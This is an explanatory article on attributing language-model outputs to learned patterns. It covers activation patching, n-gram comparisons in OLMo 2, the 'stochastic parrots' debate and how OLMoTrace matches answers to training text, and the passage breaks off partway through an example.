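# How to find which learned patterns produce a language model's output

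## What it means for a learned pattern to drive an output

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Engineers train the network on an enormous body of text instead of writing the rules that produce those probabilities. Training leaves regularities in the network's numbers, such as that "Prize" usually follows "Nobel Peace", that a plural subject takes a plural verb, and that the Colosseum is in Rome. A learned pattern is any such regularity, shallow or abstract, that affects what the model writes.

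*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the output of language models entirely to linguistic patterns and statistical regularities learned in training. Finding which of these produced a particular answer matters most when the answer is wrong or biased, or when a doctor or lawyer plans to rely on it. Researchers call this attribution, which means assigning shares of responsibility for an output to parts of the prompt, the model or the training data.

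### From a prompt to the next token

Models read and write tokens. In English a token is usually a whole word, because English makes up so much of the training text, while words in other languages tend to break into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which the model replaces with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand values learned in training.

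The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, which work on one token at a time. The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It adds to it, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write as

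$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. The final activation is therefore the original embedding plus whatever each layer added, and one can take a sum apart term by term.

From the final activation at the last position the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

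$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The system then has to select a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so it would print "all" every time. Most systems instead sample from the probabilities, and would print "the" on about a third of runs. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. The system appends the selected token to the prompt and runs the computation again, until the model generates a token that marks the end.

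The printed answer depends partly on random sampling, so it usually makes more sense to explain the logits or probabilities than the word that was sampled. An answer of a few paragraphs also consists of hundreds of separate predictions, each of which takes the earlier tokens as input, so an early token chosen by chance can affect everything after it.

### What training leaves in the weights

A model's weights are the values set during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the weights start out random and the model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For the prediction above, the penalty is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction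 that lowers the penalty. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

Training a model to predict the next word reinforces any pattern that improves its predictions, whether the pattern reflects a fact or a stereotype. Jurafsky and Martin give several example sentences with the last word missing. In one, the missing word is "flowers" and follows a list of roses, dahlias and peonies, so a model can learn the category those words belong to. A model can learn some arithmetic from completing "The square root of 4 is". From "The professor said that", it may learn to associate professors with the word "he", if the training text often continues that way.

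Training on one sentence changes a vast number of weights by minute amounts, and other sentences change the same weights, so the network contains no readable list of rules with a separate entry for each learned pattern. Examining individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, which van Duijn and colleagues set out, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons and store each feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons.

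Learned patterns vary widely. The simplest are pairs and short runs of words that often occur together. Others follow grammar. Researchers have found attention heads that link a direct object to its verb, and others that link "her" to the woman it refers to. Induction heads implement a rule that doesn't depend on particular words. If token A appeared earlier in the prompt followed by token B, and A now appears again, the head copies B as the likely next token. Other patterns involve meaning, such as "big" and "enormous" lying on the same scale, with "enormous" further along.

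Different learned patterns can produce the same token, so the output alone doesn't show which one produced it. After "Nobel Peace", a model might produce "Prize" because the three words often occur together, or because the full phrase appeared earlier in the prompt and an induction head copied the word from there.

Post-training adds more regularities to the same weights. A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model continued in English with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model to predict good responses to many thousands of instructions. They then use preference alignment, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. Many developers finish with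 reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

A model can learn patterns from preference data that the people who made the data didn't intend. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the rejected reply is "Yes." The preferred reply starts with an admission of ignorance, followed by the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". A model trained on that pair could learn to hedge or to write longer replies as easily as it could learn anything about ketchup.

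### "Drives" as a counterfactual claim

A pattern drives an output if the output would have been different without the pattern. Philosophers and lawyers call this the but-for test. *Skill Path* (2024), a paper on finding language skills inside models, quotes it as two conditions: if A occurs, B occurs, and if A does not occur, B does not occur.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and has only two possible continuations, "Rome" with a logit of 3 and "Paris" with a logit of 2. (These numbers are invented; a real model would give "Rome" a much higher probability.) Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the probability of "Rome" is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73, and that of "Paris" is about 0.27. Now suppose that 1.5 of the 3 points for "Rome" come from a learned association between the Colosseum and Rome. Without them, the logit for "Rome" falls to 1.5 while "Paris"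 stays at 2, and the probability of "Rome" drops to 4.5 / 11.9, or about 0.38. The association drove the output in this example, because removing it changes the answer under greedy decoding from "Rome" to "Paris".

Small changes to the numbers show how much the word "drove" is carrying:

| What the pattern contributes | Probability of "Rome" with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to "Rome" | 0.73 | 0.38 |
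| 0.5 to "Rome" | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 to both cities | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 to "Rome", when its logit starts at 8 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Driving comes in degrees, since a contribution of 0.5 matters even when it doesn't decide the output. It is also always relative to some alternative. A pattern that favours city names in general, and raises both tokens equally, doesn't affect the choice between them, though it might be the whole reason the model names a city at all. The size of a contribution also depends on how it is measured. In the last row, the same 1.5 points barely change the probability because the softmax flattens out near certainty, so a contribution that is large in logits can be negligible in probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric, and of how to disrupt the model, could lead to quite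 different conclusions about which components mattered.

The counterfactual reading rules out much evidence that looks persuasive. A training document may closely resemble an answer without having contributed to it, since the model might have given the same answer without that document. Correct behaviour is also weak evidence. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a program that labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, as a reader would. The program uses a keyword list in which "great", "good" and "love" mean positive and "bad", "worst" and "hate" mean negative, and it labels anything else positive. Both labels would be correct whether the program understood sentiment or only matched keywords. Testing it on "The movie wasn't great" would reveal the difference, because the keyword list would label that positive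 too.

The but-for test is known to fail when an outcome has two causes that are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a man, Bob, who dies after both Jane and Julie poison him. If either dose was enough to kill him, Bob would have died without Jane's and would have died without Julie's, so the test counts neither poisoning as a cause. Similarly, if a model has two sufficient routes to "Rome", removing just one doesn't change the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on neural networks systematically miss causes for this reason.

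The same paper warns against chaining results together, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. In the standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

If removing a pattern changes the output, that is good reason to think the pattern was driving it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the pattern wasn't driving it, because another pattern may have taken over the same function after the removal.

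### Three places to look

One can apply the test to the prompt, to the computation inside the model, or to the training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that a separate research community grew up around each of these, with its own vocabulary, although their methods have much in common. Their methods all either remove or alter something and measure the effect, or estimate the effect using calculus or a simple linear model.

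Researchers can test which parts of the prompt affected an output by replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre", or deleting a sentence, and comparing the output's probability before and after. The prompt includes text that the user may never see, such as the developer's standing instructions or documents fetched by a search tool. These experiments need no access to the weights, so outsiders can run them on commercial models. They don't show how the model got from the words in the prompt to its answer.

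Researchers need access to a model's weights to find which layers, heads or features turned "Colosseum" into a higher score for "Rome". The most detailed form of this analysis produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features raised or lowered the activation of others on a single prompt.

To find where a pattern came from, researchers look for the training examples that produced it. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether the answer changes. Pretraining a large commercial model can take months, so nobody tests individual sentences this way. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the substitutes, including influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. The survey also shows that researchers differ over what to count as an example. Some score individual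 tokens, most score whole documents or samples, and others score entire collections of text.

These investigations can seem to conflict about a single output. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which an analysis of the input shows no reliance on a sensitive attribute, such as race, while an analysis of the components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. Both findings can be right, because the bias may enter through words that only correlate with the attribute.

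### Four basic tools

Most research on a model's internals uses a few kinds of experiment, of which ablation is the bluntest. The researcher overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes using the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning to the network. Either way, ablation removes too much at once. An activation partway through "The Colosseum is in" may encode that the sentence is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and overwriting the activation removes all three.

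Ablation also runs into the poisoners' problem, because when researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that normally contribute little start doing the same job. One study found that these backups restored about 70% of the loss. In the Rome example, a backup of that strength would restore 1.05 of the missing 1.5 points, leaving the probability at 0.63 instead of 0.38. The experimenter would still see an effect, but would badly underestimate it.

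Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component handles something that differs between the two prompts, which can only be the landmark or what follows from it. The experimenter then repeats the test for every other component. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language.

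van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score, for a "clean" prompt that yields the target token and a "corrupted" one that does not:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the corrupted one. If patching a single clean activation into the corrupted run raises that probability to 0.65, the effect is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. A score near 1 means that the activation alone was enough to restore the answer.

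The direction of the patch determines whether the experiment tests if a component is necessary for an output or sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows that the head, the neuron and each word's embedding are all necessary, because damaging any of them spoils the answer. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows that only the neuron is sufficient by itself. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing. When two components back each other up, either one is sufficient to produce the answer, so damaging only one has no effect.

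Steering adds to a model's activations rather than replacing or deleting parts of them. The researcher finds a direction in the activations that seems to represent a concept such as truthfulness, and adds it while the model runs. Unlike model editing, this leaves the weights unchanged. If the outputs become more truthful, the direction can affect truthfulness, but the result doesn't show whether the model used that direction when it ran on the original prompt without steering.

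A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's saved activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the text, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap. For example, a probe might detect the sentiment of a film review from a layer whose record of sentiment has no effect on the next token. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by removing the direction that the probe found, running the model again, and checking whether the probabilities change.

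## Verb tense after a year: how much word counts explain

After "In 1990 there", a language model nearly always writes "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", it favours "will" or "is". The model may represent the present year and choose the tense to match. A simpler explanation is that its training text contains "In 1990 there was" many times and "In 1990 there is" hardly ever, and the model reproduces those proportions. This is easy to test because the output is one token with few likely candidates, and for some models anyone can download the training text and count how often each phrase appears.

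van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, did the counting for OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data along with the weights. They ran the prompt "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and recorded the probabilities of "was" and "were" (past) and of "is", "are" and "will" (present or future). Their main measure is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past ones. They call it the associative current year; "switch year" is shorter. Across 13 pretrained models from several developers, the switch year missed the end of the training data by an average of only ten months.

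### Two ways of counting

An n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, using only counts. Suppose a body of text contains "in 1990 there" 100 times, followed by "was" 80 times, "were" 15 times and "is" 5 times. A 4-gram model then gives "was" a probability of 0.80, "were" 0.15 and "is" 0.05, so the past tense gets 0.95.

The trouble is that most long sequences never occur, even in an enormous text. If "in 1990 there remained" is missing, the model above gives "remained" a probability of zero, which is plainly wrong. Backoff deals with this by dropping the earliest word of the context and trying again. In the version called Stupid Backoff, each step down usually costs a factor of 0.4:

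$$S(w \mid c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)} & \text{if } \text{count}(c\,w) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(w \mid c') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the next word, $c$ is the context and $c'$ is the context without its first word. Suppose "1990 there remained" is missing too, but "remained" follows 20 of the 10,000 occurrences of "there" (these counts are also invented). The score is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.002, or 0.00032. The scores no longer add up to 1, hence the name, but they take little computation.

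van Adrichem and colleagues needed only two outcomes, past and not past, so they used a simpler remedy and added one to each count. In the example the past tense gets 96 / 102, or 0.94, and a year that the text never mentions gets 0.5 for each outcome.

The other model, a co-occurrence model, counts sentences that contain both "in 1990" and any of the five verbs, regardless of word order. It matches far more text, but that includes sentences like "The museum is in a factory that closed in 1990", which adds to the count for "is" even though "is" doesn't describe 1990.

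### OLMo 2 against its own training text

OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, curated mix. The researchers built both count models from samples of each stage's data and compared the count models' switch years with those of the one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

| | Switch year, stage 1 | Switch year, stage 2 |
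|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2022 | 2024 |
| n-gram model | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence model | 2017 | 2023 |

All four models shift to later years when the data change. The n-gram model stays within two years of both language models throughout, but the co-occurrence model is four or five years early in stage 1.

A switch year can agree by luck, so the researchers also compared the full set of tense probabilities using cross-entropy. This is the average penalty for predicting one distribution with another, and lower means closer. The n-gram model scored between 0.34 and 0.36 against the two language models, and the co-occurrence model between 0.61 and 0.78. For comparison they built a baseline from the same counts with the year left out, so that it gives every year the same mix of tenses. Against the larger model after stage 2, the n-gram baseline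 scored 0.48 and the n-gram model 0.36. Conditioning on the year clearly improves the fit, though by less than the matching switch years might suggest. (The best possible score isn't zero either, because even a perfect match leaves some uncertainty about the tense.)

The shift between stages is stronger evidence than the fit at any one moment. It comes close to an intervention, since the same network continued training on different text and its output changed as the counts did. But the stage 2 text differs from the stage 1 text in many ways, so a model that tracked the date without using word counts would probably have changed too.

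### Why a match does not prove use

The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the text. In the invented example, a model that stored a count for every year would therefore write "was" after 1990 about 95% of the time, and so would a model that compared 1990 with an internal date. Training pushes a model to match the counts whatever its mechanism, so a match doesn't show which of the two mechanisms it uses. Telling them apart requires prompts on which they would give different results, or an intervention on the activations.

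van Adrichem and colleagues tried both. One of their alternative prompts was "In the magic show in [year], there magically", which can hardly have occurred in the training text for one year, let alone a hundred. The tense still switched consistently, so a table of exact four-word strings cannot be the whole explanation. A looser link between year and tense could be.

Other prompts named events instead of years, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, well after OLMo 2's data ended. The model still mostly predicted the past tense for this and other future events. Either it failed to recall when the games would be, or the recalled date had no effect on the verb. In both cases, the switch in tense seems to depend on the prompt containing a written year, which is hard to explain if the model uses a general sense of what is past.

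In a further test, the researchers put a line such as "The current year is 1988" in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. They had fine-tuned a version of the smaller OLMo 2 to use such lines. When asked for the current year, this model correctly named 94.6% of 351 target years, but its switch year matched the target for only 1.7%. When told the year was 1988, for example, it answered "1988" but still used the past tense for years up to about 2021. Among the newer models tested, even the most responsive, Qwen3.5-27B, moved its switch year to the target only 53.3% of the time, although it named the stated year every time.

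The results so far favour an explanation close to the word counts, but the experiment on the activations complicates this. The researchers searched the larger OLMo 2 for a single direction that controlled tense. They swapped the value along a candidate direction between two prompts with different years, and adjusted the direction until the tense followed the swapped value. They found one at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Random directions produced the expected tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense was already the same. The same search in a network with random weights found no such direction.

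Values along the direction also transferred from numbers that weren't years. When the researchers took the value from "1789" in an arithmetic problem and inserted it into a prompt about a year, the verb usually changed tense to match, with over 90% success in five of the early layers. This would be unexpected if the model stored a separate count for each string "In [year] there". More likely, the model sorts four-digit numbers into something like past and not past, and uses that to set the tense. The counts in the training text would then explain why the boundary lies where it does, without the model looking up any counts.

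Work on artificial languages gives another reason for caution. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) starts from a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can represent any n-gram model, but training doesn't necessarily produce that model. Transformers learned arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less well than simple counting did.

### N-grams over the course of training

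Verb tense after a year is a narrow case that favours explanations based on word counts. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied ordinary sentences using 1,418 model snapshots, most of them saved at intervals during training. The snapshots came from models including the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, several GPT-2 models, and 18 small models of their own in three designs, two of them not transformers.

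For each of about 78,000 words in sentences from the web, the researchers recorded the log-probability that each snapshot gave to the word. They also computed the word's log-probability under n-gram models of one to five words, using Stupid Backoff. They took the counts from each model's training text using infini-gram, an index that returns the frequency of any phrase. They excluded sentences that appeared in the training text, so no model could have memorised them.

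Early in training, the models correlated most strongly with single-word frequency, then with the frequency of two-word sequences, then three, and so on up to five. As the correlations with longer sequences rose, those with shorter ones fell, most of all in the largest models. The order was the same in all three designs.

Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities: single-word frequency, five-word sequence probability, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. The fit peaks early in training, when single-word frequency has its strongest effect and the model does little more than favour common words. It then drops sharply, levelling off somewhere above 50% in the largest models. The drop comes as those models start to do better on standard tests, so the unexplained variance probably includes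 much of what makes a trained model useful. Some of it may also come from longer n-grams, since the researchers stopped at five-word sequences.

An earlier attempt, Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), compared the model's top choice instead of its probabilities. It built rules out of n-gram counts, for instance by combining the statistics of several shorter pieces of the context. Michaelov and colleagues report that a rule could reproduce the model's top prediction 68 to 79% of the time, depending on the text and how the rule was chosen. But the procedure picks the best rule for each token separately, so it shows only that a suitable rule exists for most predictions. That is a weaker result than finding one fixed rule that gets 70% of them right in advance.

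There is some direct evidence that language models contain n-gram mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues cite neurons that respond to particular short sequences, and a small set of components in the Pythia models that predicts the next word from the current word alone. Those components persist through training, but they seem to become less effective later.

Another approach is to change the word counts and retrain. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens each. They selected documents to bring the training text's vocabulary closer to that of seven benchmark tests, and varied how strict the selection was. With one of their two sources, accuracy on those tests rose at every step, by about 14 percentage points per one-bit improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other tests showed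 no such trend. Word frequencies in the training text therefore predict the effect of changing the data, which a correlation between finished models could not show. This doesn't mean that the models use word frequencies to answer, because selecting documents by vocabulary also selects their subjects and style.

### The dispute over "stochastic parrots"

These studies follow an older argument about whether language models do anything except recombine surface statistics. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave one side the slogan "stochastic parrots". They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". In a University of Washington news article about the paper, Bender emphasized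 that the text seems coherent but has "no communicative intent".

The slogan has since spread well beyond that description. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), Bender writes that she has never said "AI is a stochastic parrot" and never will. She applies the phrase to language models used to produce text, which she still describes as systems that closely model which bits of words tend to occur together. Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy increasingly contested in a close reading of the original passage.

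The claim that a language model has learned only statistics is testable if "statistics" means shallow regularities, such as which tokens tend to appear near each other. If the word covers any regularity in text, however abstract, then a model trained on text can't have learned anything else, and no experiment could count against the claim. Two studies from 2026 test versions of the narrower claim.

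Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so that nothing in the input linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech. They tested prompts such as a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". If the network had learned the link, it should give the spoken "book" a higher probability there than after a note about a toy.

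There was an advantage, and it grew throughout training. To test whether shared occurrences explained it, the researchers took 100 nouns and counted how many 512-token stretches of text contained both of each noun's tokens. Early in training, nouns with higher counts showed a larger advantage. Later, that relationship weakened while the advantage kept growing. In an LSTM, an older type of network without attention heads, the advantage was small and barely grew, but it tracked the counts more and more closely.

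They also found about seven attention heads that carried information from the word in the note to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching off those heads raised the network's surprise at the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. This is causal evidence of a mechanism for matching the two tokens, which word counts alone could not provide.

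It is less clear how much the experiment shows about meaning. A count over 512 tokens is crude, and finer statistics might have tracked the result more closely. The rule that the heads implement, roughly "say the thing that the note just mentioned", is also a regularity of the transcripts, though a fairly abstract one. The notes are words too, so the experiment links one set of symbols to another, as Wu and colleagues accept. They repeated the test with image features in place of the notes and found the same pattern, though somewhat weaker, which partly answers this last objection.

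By contrast, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, studied only the outputs of finished models. They described invented languages in plain English, without example sentences, and chose rules that required text that familiar word patterns would discourage. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 without post-training, and Qwen3 with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. They ran each rule 50 times per model.

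One set of prompts tested whether seeing rare letter pairs in a prompt was enough to make a model use them. The model had to write an ordinary English story, an English story after a prompt that listed rare letter pairs, or a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's median output, the listed pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. If the model were only echoing its prompt, the last two figures should have been similar. The pretrained Llama hardly used the pairs in any condition, and its results for the second and third were statistically indistinguishable.

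Another rule required an irrelevant extra verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When the researchers added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, the similarity between the paired verbs fell in every model. The models changed in the requested direction even though neighbouring verbs in English text strongly tend to share a topic.

The hardest rules required translations that combined 15 or more constraints. In one, the correct answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 in reasoning mode reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match, and occasionally matched the key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama scored zero. The researchers searched eight large bodies of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

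Even a few exact translations refute the claim that shallow word statistics explain everything these models write, because copying familiar sequences would lead to wrong answers. But performance dropped steeply when the letters disappeared, which suggests that the models still rely heavily on familiar forms. Neither result addresses Bender's point about communicative intent, and Zimmerman and colleagues say that they are not claiming human-like understanding. The outputs also cannot show why a translation failed. The model may never have represented the rule, or it may have represented it but been unable to produce the symbols. Only examining its activations could distinguish between these explanations.

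## Finding an answer's phrases in the training text

To study verb tense, the researchers chose a phrase in advance and counted it in the training text. OLMoTrace instead takes an answer that a model has already given and looks for phrases in it that also occur in the model's training text. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, that text contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training examples, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds. The user then sees the answer with some phrases highlighted, beside a panel of documents that contain them.

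The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for three of its models, two sizes of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. In November 2025 Ai2 extended it to a newer family, including a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Anyone with a model's full training text could do the same for that model, but most developers keep theirs private. Researchers have also used OLMoTrace to look for the source of moral judgments.

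### One lookup for the longest match

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) timed the tool on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens. An answer of that length contains about 105,000 different runs of consecutive tokens, and scanning trillions of tokens for each run would take too long. The tool therefore uses infini-gram, an index that stores the training text as a suffix array. Michaelov and colleagues used the same index for their word counts.

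A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The suffix array lists all the starting points in the alphabetical order of the suffixes. If the whole training text were "the tower was built for the fair", the list would be:

1. built for the fair
2. fair
3. for the fair
4. the fair
5. the tower was built for the fair
6. tower was built for the fair
7. was built for the fair

Suffixes that begin with the same words end up next to each other, as in a dictionary. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, here 4 and 5. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.

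Suppose a model's answer ends with "built for the king". The program has to find the longest beginning of that phrase that occurs in the training text. Liu and colleagues found that a single lookup of the whole phrase is enough, so the program doesn't need to look up "built", then "built for", and so on until a lookup fails. The phrase isn't in the list, but the search ends where it would belong, between entries 1 and 2. Entry 1 starts with the same three words and entry 2 starts with a different word, so the longest match is "built for the".

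No other entry in the list can match more of the phrase's opening words than the better-matching neighbour does. Because the list is alphabetical, if an entry further up began with the phrase's first four words, every entry between it and the phrase's place in the list, including the neighbour, would begin with them too.

The program repeats this lookup from every token of the answer, many at a time, so disk speed limits how fast it finishes. The developers split the index into 12 pieces, and each lookup takes 40 steps in each piece, with two disk reads per step, for a total of 960 reads per starting token. At 80,000 reads per second, 458 tokens should take about 5.5 seconds. The measured average was 4.46 seconds.

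In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt the tool from its published description because they found that Ai2 had released only a wrapper around the search engine. The lookup returned the correct length in all 19,080 of their tests.

### From matches to a ranked list of documents

OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps. It finds the matching spans, filters them, retrieves documents, merges overlaps and ranks the documents. The first step consists mostly of the lookups. A span may not start or end partway through a word, and it may contain a full stop or line break only at its end. The program also drops any span that lies inside a longer one. In the example, the lookup from "for" finds "for the", which the program drops because it is part of "built for the".

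Many of the remaining spans are stock phrases that occur in thousands of unrelated documents. To filter them out, the program multiplies together the frequencies of each span's tokens, where a token's frequency is its share of all tokens in the training text. It keeps the spans with the lowest products. For example, a span of three rare tokens with frequencies of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 has a product of $10^{-12}$. A span of six common tokens, each with a frequency of 0.02, has a product of $6.4 \times 10^{-11}$, so the three-token span ranks higher even though it is half as long. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up, so a 458-token answer keeps 23.

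Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans. When they switched to the frequency product, the share of answers whose top document was relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

For each span that survives, the program retrieves up to ten passages from the training text, choosing ten at random if there are more. It then merges passages from the same document, and merges overlapping spans into one highlight. This reduces clutter on the screen, but the merged highlight can mislead readers. If one document contains "built for the" and another contains "for the 1962 fair", the highlight covers "built for the 1962 fair", which may not occur anywhere in the training text. Barmina and colleagues' version merges two spans only if the combined phrase also occurs in the training text.

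To put the documents in order, the program uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the query words it contains:

$$\text{score}(D) = \sum_{w} \text{IDF}(w) \times \frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|D|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ of the query, $f_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ is the document's length and avg is the average length. The constants $k$ and $b$ are often 1.5 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If $n$ of $N$ documents contain the word, a common version is

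$$\text{IDF}(w) = \ln \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}$$

Among 100 documents, a word that occurs in two has a weight of 3.7, and a word that occurs in 40 has a weight of 0.4. The fraction in the first formula limits the benefit of repetition. In a document of average length, it equals 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it always stays below 2.5. Longer documents get a lower value for the same count because they would contain more of the query's words anyway.

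In OLMoTrace, the query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer, and the collection is only the documents just retrieved. Documents on the same topic as the conversation therefore rank higher.

To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues had a human expert grade the top five documents for each of the 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a passage on heart attack symptoms would get 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a symptom of breast cancer 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o graded the same results slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The developers then used GPT-4o's grades to adjust the settings, after which its average grades were 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the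 top five. No human graded the final version, so some of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4o grades.

### What a match can explain

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool found the same words in at least ten training documents. A reader can open the documents and see which websites they came from to help decide whether to believe the claim, but the matches don't establish how the model produced the sentence.

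Another example involves a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model had to work out how many ways there are to choose 4 things from 10, and it correctly wrote

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

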